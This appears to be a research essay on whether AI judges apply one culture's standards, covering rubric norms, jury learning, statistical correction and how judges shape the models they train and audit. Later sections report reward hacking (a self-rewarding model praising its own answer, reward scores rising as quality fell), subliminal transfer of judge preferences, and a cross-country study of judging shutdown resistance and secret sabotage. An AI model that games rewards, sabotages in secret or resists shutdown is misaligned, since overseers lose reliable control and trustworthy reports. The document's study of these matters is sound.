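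We can't infer from either claim how a model will behave as a judge. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which models' answers to a values questionnaire barely correlated (0.04) with how the same models completed descriptions of everyday situations. To find out whether a judge favours individualist advice, a developer should give it pairs of replies that differ mainly in individualism and use the rubric it will have in practice. The developer should also swap the order of the replies, allow ties, try more than one scale, and have people from the relevant groups rate the same pairs. If the judge prefers the individualist replies across formats, and more than those people do, it probably does favour individualist advice.

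## Can a judge be made to follow the standards of several groups?

In the picture study, telling AI judges to answer as Americans only partly changed their scores, and showing them five of a group's ratings didn't help. Developers can also write a group's standard into the rubric, train the judge on ratings from several groups, have it predict how raters will split, or leave some of the work to people. All of these options still need people from each group to write the standard or provide ratings.

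### Written norms

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that were given the relevant norm. The norms came from the Cultural Atlas, an online collection of country profiles. A language model turned the profiles of 75 countries into 9,261 situations, each based on one norm. In a Thai example, which is close to our case of the manager with the wrong figure, a colleague has just presented a plan with several errors, and the norm is that people generally avoid criticising others directly.

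Three models gave advice on these situations. Two judges, built on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, then labelled the advice as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the norm. Three people labelled 65 of the responses using the same information, giving 105 labels in total. The people agreed with the two judges on whether a response was aligned 86% and 87% of the time (kappa 0.72 and 0.73). The judges were stricter, labelling about 49% of the responses as aligned, compared with 59% for the people.

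The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.6 to 0.85. The study doesn't report how well the three people agreed with one another, so the judge's kappa can't be compared with agreement between humans. Still, a kappa of 0.72 is much higher than most of the figures for value-laden rubrics in earlier sections.

As in *CURE*, the written norm probably explains much of this, because the judges can check the advice against the norm instead of making a value judgment. The human raters had the same task, so their agreement with the judges doesn't show that people in Thailand would approve of the advice.

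It then matters who wrote the norms. In this study, they all came from a single source, the Atlas, which treats each country as a unit and leaves no room for differences between regions or generations. Three people rated how well 200 of the situations reflected the Atlas's norms, and the average was 4.79 out of 5. They did not check whether the Atlas accurately describes the people in each country.

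A mistaken norm could do a lot of damage because models tend to follow whatever norm they read. When the prompt named the country and stated the opposite of the documented norm, the share of advice aligned with the documented norm fell from 58–75% to 16–43%, depending on the model. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, the share was 5–8%. These models were giving advice rather than judging it, but a judge may be no better able to detect a false norm, since its task is to apply its rubric.

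Arif and colleagues also trained the models on examples of false norms. This raised the share of aligned advice under a false norm to between 85% and 93%, but the models followed true norms 5 to 7 percentage points less often. The researchers warn that a model trained this way could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their community.

A developer serving several groups can write a rubric for each, run the judge once per rubric, and keep the scores separate. In the manager example, the scores would show that correcting the manager in the meeting meets country A's norm but breaks country B's.

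### Too many rules in one prompt

Putting every group's norms into one prompt is cheaper than checking each norm separately, but it can change the judge's verdicts. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Each judge checked every conversation against all the rules together, then against each rule in a separate call.

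The researchers coded "violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0. Breaking any one rule breaks the whole set, so a consistent judge's verdict on the set, *Y*, should equal the highest of its separate verdicts, *y*ᵢ:

$$Y = \max_i \, y_i$$

The judges broke this equation in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when they saw two rules, and in 40% to 80% when they saw all 57. For each judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and the judge was nearly always more lenient when it saw all the rules.

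Liao and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user who felt "a bit buzzed" asked about taking the wheel from a drunker driver, and the chatbot urged them to do it. GPT-OSS-120B found a violation when it checked only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but labelled the advice safe when it checked all 57 rules.

Some of the growth with the number of rules occurs because each added rule gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses each time it checks a rule. If these errors are independent, 57 separate checks will flag about 68% of harmless responses at least once. The study has no human verdicts, so it can't show how often the lenient verdict was wrong. Many of the largest shifts were on matters of style, such as being concise or warm.

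Requiring judges to give a verdict on every rule before their overall verdict helped three of the six and made two worse. Training one judge to match its own separate verdicts reduced the share of new conversations on which it was inconsistent from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules also helped. With the two best rewrites, verdicts became consistent on about a fifth of new conversations and inconsistent on 4%. Both rewrites explicitly added which rules take precedence.

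A precedence rule for norms from different groups would require someone to decide whether country A's norm or country B's prevails. Checking one norm per call avoids that decision, but 57 norms need 57 calls per response. Each norm also needs its own validation. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, 2026) found that judges with strong overall results could be less reliable in the rarer cases where a response met a requirement only partly or not at all.

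### Choosing the jury

A written norm works only if someone can state the standard. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that instead learns the standard from people's ratings. The method predicts how each rater in a dataset would label a new item and lets the user decide whose predicted labels count.

The user chooses the makeup of a jury, usually of 12 people, by describing who should fill each seat, for example six women and six men. The system draws raters who fit these descriptions from the dataset, predicts the score each would give and averages the scores. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and reports the median of these averages.

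Suppose people rate the advice to correct the manager from 0 (fine) to 4 (very inappropriate), and the system flags anything that averages above 1. The predicted scores average 0.5 for raters in A and 1.9 for raters in B. With *n*ᴬ and *n*ᴮ seats for the two countries, the jury's expected score is:

$$v = \frac{0.5\,n_A + 1.9\,n_B}{12}$$

The last column assumes that individual scores within each country have a standard deviation of 1. All these numbers are invented.

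| Seats for A | Seats for B | Expected score | Verdict | Juries of this composition that would flag the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.85 | Not flagged | 30% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.97 | Not flagged | 45% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.08 | Flagged | 61% |

Moving two seats from A to B flips the verdict, even though no one's predicted opinion has changed. Gordon and colleagues built a search for the smallest change in seats that flips a verdict, so users can see how much the verdict depends on the composition. The composition can also vary with the subject. For instance, a platform might reserve half the seats for women when a comment is about women.

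The researchers trained the system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. On new comments, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. A version given raters' groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement came from information about individuals, which fits the earlier evidence that group membership predicts a person's labels poorly.

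Jury learning also made the errors more equal. The standard classifier was off by 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while the jury system was off by 0.65 and 0.62. This is some of the best evidence that a system can fit smaller groups better without fitting others worse. However, the test used new comments but no new raters. A jury can only include people whose ratings the system already has, so the system can't represent a community if none of its members were recruited as raters.

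When moderators of online communities chose their own juries, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times their share in the dataset. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 14% of comments. Part of that difference may come from better predictions rather than from the juries' composition.

A language model could in principle simulate the missing raters. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), simulated ratings generally fitted large and small demographic groups about equally well, with exceptions such as politeness ratings by people without a high school diploma. The simulations were also weak on tasks where people disagreed a lot, as they often do on value questions.

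### Ratings from five countries

A judge can learn a group's preferences only if the responses it trains on differ in ways the group cares about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that responses often don't differ in these ways. The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and chose among four answers to each. Most of the answer sets varied along one of Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions of cultural values.

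People's preferences varied widely within each of the five countries but differed little between countries. A judge with one standard per country would therefore miss most of the variation on everyday requests like these. The researchers suggest that more political questions might have divided the countries more.

The team then had 21 models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. But this figure excludes every case where someone chose the fourth answer, an ordinary response from Llama 3.3 70B. People chose that answer 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States, so the models probably satisfy people more than 41% of the time.

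The lack of variety is still a problem for training. When a model wrote four separate answers to a request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. The share rose to 60% when the researchers asked for four answers "that represent diverse values". Models trained on the more varied answers learned to express whichever value the researchers chose and beat the original models about 70% to 90% of the time. Models trained on ordinary answers did little better than chance. The same AI judge chose the training examples and scored the results, so the experiment shows that the values became learnable but doesn't show that people liked the new answers.

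The team used the more varied method to build the Community Alignment dataset, first released in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 requests, which is enough to study disagreement on individual items.

The study's AI judge, built on GPT-4o, decided which of two answers better expressed a given value. The table compares its choices with the researchers' labels.

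| Dimension | Survey answers, in five languages | Answers from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional or secular-rational | 80–84% | 86% |
| Survival or self-expression | 88–91% | 78% |

The dimension that was harder on the survey answers was easier on PRISM, so neither is consistently harder for this judge. Judging from the published decimals, the survey test had only about 90 comparisons per dimension, and the five languages used translations of the same answers. The PRISM test had 120 comparisons and a slightly different prompt that allowed ties.

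Traditional values also cover religion and family ties, so the first row doesn't measure hierarchy alone. The judge only had to recognise a value, so its accuracy doesn't show that it could predict which answer a Brazilian or an Indian would prefer.

### Predicting how raters will split

Jury learning needs to know who gave each rating. A simpler approach trains the judge to predict only the share of raters who will choose each label. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, training reduces the gap between the judge's probability for each label, *q*ᵢ, and the share of people who chose it, *p*ᵢ:

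$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

*D* is zero when the two match. A few raters give only a rough estimate of the true shares, so the method also trains the judge on the most unfavourable shares close to the observed ones. Chen and colleagues report that this method predicted the spread of ratings better than training on the most common label did.

*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) leaves the judge's parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to its internal activity at one layer. The paper tests four small models on up to 14 sets of human ratings, covering summaries, conversations, code and other material. For the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance between predicted and actual rating distributions fell from 0.565 to 0.352, on a measure that runs from 0 to about 0.83. The best method that adjusted only the judge's outputs reached 0.377, and retraining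 the model with an approach like that of Chen and colleagues reached 0.338.

The distance fell from 0.683 to 0.348 on the set closest to a value domain, which contains people's verdicts on everyday moral dilemmas. But the method needs human ratings for each criterion, and in early tests a correction learned on one set transferred poorly to others. A developer couldn't assume that one learned from ratings of politeness would work for hierarchy.

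Both studies measure fit to the whole rater pool, which is weak evidence of whether a judge reflects minority views. Suppose 90% of the pool is from country A, where one person in six objects to correcting the manager publicly, and 10% is from country B, where three in four object. Overall, 22.5% object. A judge that ignored B and predicted A's 16.7% would have a cross-entropy of 0.54, compared with 0.53 for a judge that predicted 22.5%, so training would hardly penalise it for ignoring B.

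Even a perfect prediction of a mixed pool's soft label doesn't show who objects, because the label itself doesn't. To find out whether the judge fits minority views, a developer would have to measure the distance between predicted and actual ratings separately for each group.

The predicted split also depends on whether raters must choose one label when both seem reasonable, the problem that Guerdan and colleagues identified. Suppose that four of ten raters find only "appropriate" reasonable, two find only "inappropriate" reasonable, and four accept both. If they must choose one label, between 40% and 80% will choose "appropriate", depending on what the last four pick. If they can select every reasonable label, 80% will select "appropriate" and 60% will select "inappropriate". A judge trained on the forced choices would learn how raters tend to choose when they accept both labels, as well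 as which labels they find reasonable.

### Correcting the average with a small human sample

Sometimes a developer only needs an average, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that people in country B would find appropriate. Prediction-powered inference estimates this by combining many cheap verdicts from a judge with a few human ratings. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula:

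$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average on all items} - \text{average of (judge} - \text{human) on the human-rated sample}$$

If the judge calls 80% of 1,000 replies appropriate, but its rate is 38 points higher than people's on a sample that both rated, the corrected estimate is 80% minus 38 points, or 42%. The formula is unbiased if the human-rated replies are typical of the full set.

The correction applies only to the domain and rater pool it came from. In this invented example, the judge's average in each sample equals its average on all the replies in that domain. The last column shows what happens if the developer pools the four equal-sized samples and subtracts the average gap of 10 points everywhere.

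| Domain and raters | Judge says "appropriate" | People say "appropriate" | Gap | Separate correction | Pooled correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, A | 80% | 78% | +2 | 78% | 70% |
| Hierarchy, B | 80% | 42% | +38 | 42% | 70% |
| Emotion, A | 60% | 70% | −10 | 70% | 50% |
| Emotion, B | 60% | 50% | +10 | 50% | 50% |

The pooled correction worsens A's estimates in both domains and leaves B's hierarchy estimate 28 points too high. Similarly, a correction based on the North American raters in *Judge's Verdict* would estimate what similar North Americans think, however many items they rated.

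Separate corrections remove the bias, but they don't save the same amount of human work for every group. For yes-or-no ratings, the variance of the estimate is:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - g^2}{m}$$

Here *p* is the judge's rate, *n* the number of items only the judge rated, *m* the number people also rated, *d* the share of items on which the judge and people disagree, and *g* the gap between their rates. With *n* = 1,000 and *m* = 100 for the hierarchy replies, if the judge disagrees with raters in A on 6% of the replies, the margin of error is 5.4 points, compared with 8.1 for the 100 human ratings alone. If it disagrees with raters in B on 42%, the margin is 10.6 points, compared with 9.7 for the human ratings alone, so adding the judge's verdicts makes the estimate for B slightly less precise.

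A refinement gives the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how accurate they are. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, with enough data, this makes the estimate at least as precise as the human ratings alone. The paper's software requires at least 15 human-rated items, because the basic method can do badly with very few. That is a bare minimum, since 15 ratings would still leave a margin of about 25 points for B.

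It therefore makes sense to collect more human ratings from the groups the judge fits worst. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) used synthetic data to test a method that does this. The method gave more precise estimates than the standard one for the minority group, especially when that group was small or the model made more errors on it. The standard method was slightly better for the majority.

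Correcting the judge before combining it with human ratings also helps. Lyu and colleagues combined their corrected judge with human ratings of 10% of the items in two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on code. Adding the corrected judge improved the estimate as much as collecting 38% to 39% more human ratings would have, while adding the uncorrected judge helped little or made the estimate worse.

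But the human sample can be misleading too. Guerdan and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference treats human ratings as the truth, so if raters had to choose one of several reasonable labels, any resulting error remains in the corrected average.

### Sending contested cases to people

A corrected average doesn't correct individual verdicts, so a developer may know that people in B would reject 58% of the replies without knowing which ones. Human labels can improve individual verdicts somewhat. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), statistical models fitted to a small number of labels made judges more accurate and their stated probabilities more reliable. But better predictions don't settle what to do when people really disagree, so a developer may prefer to send those cases to a person.

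A developer could find such cases by checking what share of juries would reach the opposite verdict, and send a case to a person when that share is more than, say, a quarter. The example with nine seats for A and three for B would be sent, because 30% of its juries would. Gordon and colleagues describe an imagined news-sharing site that uses its jury to decide which comments moderators should see first, but they didn't test whether this improves moderation.

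Predictions for the whole pool can miss cases that divide two groups. Suppose a system sends a case to human reviewers when it expects 30% to 70% of raters to object. If nine in ten raters come from A, only 22.5% of the pool would object to the advice about the manager, so the system would not send it for review. Separate predictions of 17% for A and 75% for B would show the conflict. The reviewers then need to include people from both countries, or the review will just repeat the majority's view.

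No such rule catches a case that the judge wrongly treats as clear. A judge that has learned only A's standard will be confident about advice that B rejects. People should therefore also review a random sample of the cases the judge handled alone, in every domain and for every group. Correcting the average also requires a random sample, because the judge's errors on contested cases aren't typical of its errors on the rest.

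## What happens when such judges train and audit other AI systems?

A model trained on a judge's verdicts can take on the judge's standard and apply it in every country where people use the model. Experiments from 2026 show that the choice of judge changes the trained model, and that a judge can pass on a simple preference through its scores alone. But no published study appears to have tested whether a cultural standard, such as a view of how to treat a superior, passes from a judge to the model it trains.

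### From one judge to the next

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems when people can't check every output, often with the help of other AI systems. Garg (2026) explains in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* that in the hardest case, the supervising model may be less capable than the model it supervises.

In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, an influential training method that uses a list of principles written by people. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better follows a principle from the list. These choices, called AI feedback, replace labels from human raters. A reward model learns to predict the choices, and its scores guide the next stage of training.

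Suppose an AI judge compares two pieces of advice for the employee whose manager has a wrong figure. The advice is equally good in other ways, but the judge prefers correcting the manager in the meeting 70% of the time and raising the error privately 30% of the time. A standard reward model gives each answer a score *r* such that:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A preference of 70% corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the two scores. Training then changes how often the model gives each answer *y*. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the usual formula, in which the new probability is proportional to the old one multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward:

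$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

The number *β* sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If the model gave each piece of advice half the time before training, it will recommend the public correction 70% of the time when *β* is 1 and 93% when *β* is 3. A mild preference in the labels can thus become nearly uniform advice. This would happen even if 70% of people did prefer the public correction, so a judge that perfectly reflects a divided community can still produce a model that mostly serves the majority.

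If the developer uses the new model as the next judge, the preference may enter the next set of labels too. This step is less certain, because a model's advice may not reliably predict how it judges.

Laboratories also use judges to audit finished models. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an audit that works much like Petri. It includes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, with scores for roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. Anthropic publishes the results as evidence of safety. In June 2026, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5. It later called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the automated audit. Besides using the judge, Anthropic reviews training data and pilot users' reports.

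*EigenBench* (2025) ranks models by how well they follow a written constitution. The models judge one another, and the judgments of those that score well count more in everyone's score. The method assumes that a model that follows the constitution well is also a better judge of whether others do. But if most of the models interpret the constitution the same way, a model with a different but reasonable interpretation will score badly and lose influence.

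### Why a small tilt matters more than random error

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + 0.3 \times \text{style} + \text{noise}$$

Here, style means a trait that one community dislikes, such as bluntness. Quality, style and noise are independent, each with a standard deviation (SD) of 1. The score's tilt towards bluntness lowers its correlation with quality only from 0.71 to 0.69. A validation with 200 answers couldn't detect that drop, because the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.61 to 0.76, which includes 0.71.

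If a model writes 16 answers to each request and the developer trains it on the one with the highest score, the chosen answers will be about 0.37 SDs blunter on average than the model's usual answers. This is because the highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 SDs above the mean, and the score's correlation with bluntness is 0.21. The table compares this judge with three others.

| What the score contains | Correlation with quality | Gain in quality (SDs) | Shift in style (SDs) |
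|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and noise | 0.71 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Quality, noise and the tilt | 0.69 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| Quality and slightly more noise | 0.69 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Average of five judges with the same tilt | 0.88 | 1.55 | 0.47 |

Slightly more noise lowers quality as much as the tilt does. But the tilt pushes every choice in the same direction, while the noise's effects on style cancel out over many requests. The reversals between experts and crowdworkers in Jha's data also mostly cancelled out, leaving the ranking of six models unchanged.

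A panel of five such judges picks much better answers but shifts the style further, because averaging reduces the noise in their judgments but not the bias they share. The judges in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* seemed to share a bias of this kind.

If the developer repeats the process five times and the answers stay as varied as at the start, the total shift is about 1.8 SDs. Real training may move a model less, because its answers tend to become more alike and developers often limit how far it can drift from its starting point.

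Existing judges have consistent stylistic preferences. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five AI judges and measured style biases of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose, while bias from the order of the answers was at most 0.04. A preference for formatting is easy to detect and fairly harmless, but a preference for bluntness is harder to notice, especially if the people who check the judge share it.

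### Does a judge's bias reach the model it trains?

The most direct evidence comes from a different paper with the same main title, *Judging the Judges*. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with five different judges, keeping the training questions and rubrics the same. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained versions scored between 0.296 and 0.339, so the best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the trained models got between 35% and 41% right.

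The judges also affected answer length. Before training, about 4% of the model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% did, compared with 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.208 on this shorter version of the test, below the untrained model's 0.266. The limit may have cut off useful parts of its answers, since every trained model beat the untrained one on the full test, which allowed much longer answers.

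*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) cites work that found a similar failure, in which a reward model's scores kept rising while the true quality of the answers fell.

Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that a judge's tendencies can carry over to a model trained with it, but it is limited evidence about values. GPT-4o mini scored the health answers, so we don't know whether people would have noticed the same differences. The researchers report repeated training runs only for science, so some of the spread in HealthBench scores may be due to chance. Neither the medical nor the science questions test whether a judge's tendencies on hierarchy or emotional expression carry over.

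Their proposed remedy might not help with values either. A model trained on the average of two judges' scores scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 achieved with each judge alone. When the researchers also ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347. On value questions, ignoring those answers would remove some contested cases from training but keep those where the judges agree because they share a bias.

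*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a preference can pass through scores with no visible trace in the text. The researchers gave a judge a favourite animal, for example by telling it that it loved elephants. A small student model then wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and the judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. The student never saw the judge's instructions or any text the judge wrote. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the student with a judge that preferred a different animal.

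The student's preference moved towards its judge's animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. Both students had under 2 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models, and the researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. However, in further tests with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those tendencies appeared in the students' answers. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that a judge's choices between pairs of answers can also transmit its preference, in some cases more strongly after a second round of training.

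Christian and colleagues studied an earlier stage in the chain by comparing ten leading reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The models scored one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. With positive prompts, Llama-based models also favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity.

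The researchers then trained reward models from both families on the same human preferences. The gap narrowed early but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and two reward models that other researchers had trained on over 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly. Human labels therefore don't completely replace the values that a reward model starts with.

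The study used one-word answers, which are very different from advice about a manager, and it compared model families with each other, not with any group of people. It also didn't train new language models with these reward models, so the last step remains untested. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that reward models often score inconsistently across languages. A model built on Qwen was most consistent in Chinese, while models built on Llama and Gemma leaned towards English.

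When a model learns from its own ratings with no outside standard, small random differences between runs can grow, as can biases the runs share. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a toy project, let a small model rate its own answers and used the ratings as its reward. All 60 runs began with the same model and questions but ended with different personas. One claimed human-like feelings, one became a party loyalist, and one rewarded itself for announcing that its answer deserved full marks.

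There is good evidence that AI judges influence visible habits in the models they train, such as response length, but little evidence that they influence the models' values. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with judges that follow either country A's or country B's norms about hierarchy, then having people from both countries rate the copies' advice.

### Whose standards would spread?

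In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas to test which culture's advice they would choose. Each dilemma had ten possible answers, one for each group of countries in the GLOBE research on leadership. The researchers hid the labels and varied the order of the answers.

| Group of countries | Share of choices (10% expected by chance) |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
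| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| English-speaking ("Anglo") | 11.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

Every model chose the Nordic answer more often than any other, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The Nordic answer was also the most common choice in all seven subject areas. Its share was highest for family (23.9%) and lowest for lifestyle (15.6%), and it was 20.6% for work.

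These figures don't show that models have Nordic values. OpenAI's o3 wrote all ten answers in English from GLOBE's descriptions, so "Nordic" means o3's idea of Nordic advice. Five reviewers checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its region, but the study didn't ask people in those regions which answer they would choose. Egyptians might also have preferred the Nordic answers, because those answers could be better advice or better written. The models also gave mixed reasons, citing loyalty to family and close groups in 38% of their explanations, more than any other GLOBE dimension, and assertiveness in only 5%.

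The imported standard is also not simply "Western". Answers written for sub-Saharan Africa did slightly better than those for English-speaking countries, and the judges in Lee and colleagues' picture study matched Chinese raters more closely. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the models' lean towards self-expression values more to the short English questionnaire than to training data. Further training on Arabic text did not move the model AceGPT towards Arab values.

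Developers can also change a judge's standard without meaning to. They train their models to have a particular character, such as a warm or cautious one, mainly to make them better assistants. In an experiment published on November 22, 2026, Garg had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, and judges slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family.

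This suggests that tests for favouritism can miss the main problem. One such test checks whether Claude models score transcripts higher when told that Claude wrote them. *Section 4b*, another summary of the report on Mythos Preview, reports a bias of under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. A judge could pass this test and still favour models that share its standard, because it can prefer an answer's style without knowing who wrote it. The Decoder, a news site, describes research in which judges favoured models that made errors similar to their own. An audit will miss any blind spot that the judge shares with the model it audits.

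### What counts as misbehaviour in twelve countries

An audit depends on a definition of bad behaviour, and people may disagree about borderline cases. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, a study from October, collected ratings from 60 people, five in each of 12 countries, including the United States, Nigeria, India, Egypt and France. The study covers six behaviours:

- resisting shutdown
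- encouraging a user's delusions
- secret sabotage
- political bias
- favouring its own outputs
- implicit stereotyping

The researchers wrote 11 questions about borderline cases, such as whether an AI agent has committed sabotage if it hides a malicious instruction but gives a correct recommendation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then turned the questions into 31 short scenes for each country. In a scene from the Philippines, the user believes in *usog*, a folk explanation of illness, and the AI rejects the belief but helps keep a log of visits and symptoms. Raters said whether the AI showed the behaviour fully, partially or not at all. Claude had already written a reason for each choice.

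The majority in every country gave the same label on only one of the 11 questions. Raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotypes than raters elsewhere, while raters in all 12 countries were lenient about encouraging delusions. Four models then labelled the same scenes. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed most closely with the majority labels (weighted kappa 0.633), followed by Gemini 3 Flash (0.631).

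Ayad and colleagues conclude that standards differ between countries and that the judges miss these differences because they default to one common view. Both conclusions are plausible, but the study can't establish either because each country's raters saw different scenes (372 in total). Pakistani raters, for example, may have been stricter about stereotypes because their scenes contained worse ones. Each country also had only about three scenes per question, so one unusual scene could change a country's result. In the picture study, by contrast, both groups rated the same pictures.

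The paper also gives no figure for how far the judges default to a common view. It reports that judges matched the majority best in countries where people agreed with one another most, but we would expect this even from a judge that understood every country equally well. The table uses the published agreement between raters to estimate the highest correlation a judge could reach with the average rating of five people. The estimate treats weighted kappa as the reliability of one rater, which is only approximately right.

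| Country | Agreement between two raters (weighted kappa) | Highest possible correlation with five raters' average |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| United States | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| India | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| France | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Agreement in France was so low that another five people could easily have produced different majority labels. The overall kappa of 0.63 also pools six behaviours and 12 countries, so part of it may just reflect differences between behaviours.

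To test for a common view, researchers would need to show the same scenes to raters in every country and have each judge label the scenes once for each country. If a judge's labels varied less between countries than the raters' labels did, the judge would be understating real differences.

The second half of the study shows that audit scores can change a lot with the setting. Gemini 3 Flash scored 13 models from 1 to 10 on each behaviour, with and without a country in the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.8 for political bias when the scenario named no country but 2.7 across the 12 countries. Kimi K2's sabotage score rose from 4.7 without a country to 8.3 with one. Each figure without a country comes from only nine conversations, and people didn't check these scores. The changes could therefore come from the models' behaviour, the scenarios or the judge's standard. Whatever the cause,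 a good audit result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

### Would human raters do better?

Human raters are often few and unrepresentative too. The best-known validation of AI judges relied mostly on graduate students, and *CuBEs* had five raters per country. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when raters come mainly from Western, educated, rich societies, the reward signal favours their assumptions. If such raters replaced an AI judge, the standard would be different but still narrow.

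A judge's bias is also steadier than that of a changing group of raters, which makes it easier to measure and correct. When Liu and colleagues added a penalty for length, the share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 43% to 0.2% for one judge, and the trained model's score didn't drop. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google has published a three-part method for auditing judges, which covers biases such as favouring long answers or related models. But developers can correct a cultural bias only after finding it, and that requires ratings from the people who would object to it.

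### Written standards and public input

A written standard can be inspected, unlike the unstated preferences of a rater pool. The 2022 constitution was a list of principles for use during training. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, from a course on training with human feedback, the document that Anthropic later trained its models on explains who Claude should be and why. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published in January, is available in full for anyone to reuse, so critics in any country can argue against specific sentences.

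But reading the document doesn't reveal how a judge will apply it. In *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no document can anticipate every value that comes up in conversation, and says it aims for good judgment that Claude can apply in context. Judges have tended to agree least with people on unstated standards. Liao and colleagues found that judges can give even a clear rule less weight when they check it as part of a long list.

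It therefore helps to examine models' behaviour as well as the document's text. Anthropic's study used 300,000 real conversations to measure how the values Claude expresses vary between models and languages. One of its scales runs from emotional warmth to rigour. Measuring judges' verdicts in a similar way could reveal whether their standards change from one version to the next.

The public can also help write the standard. In 2023, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. In its collective alignment work in 2025, OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and changed parts of its Model Spec that differed from their views.

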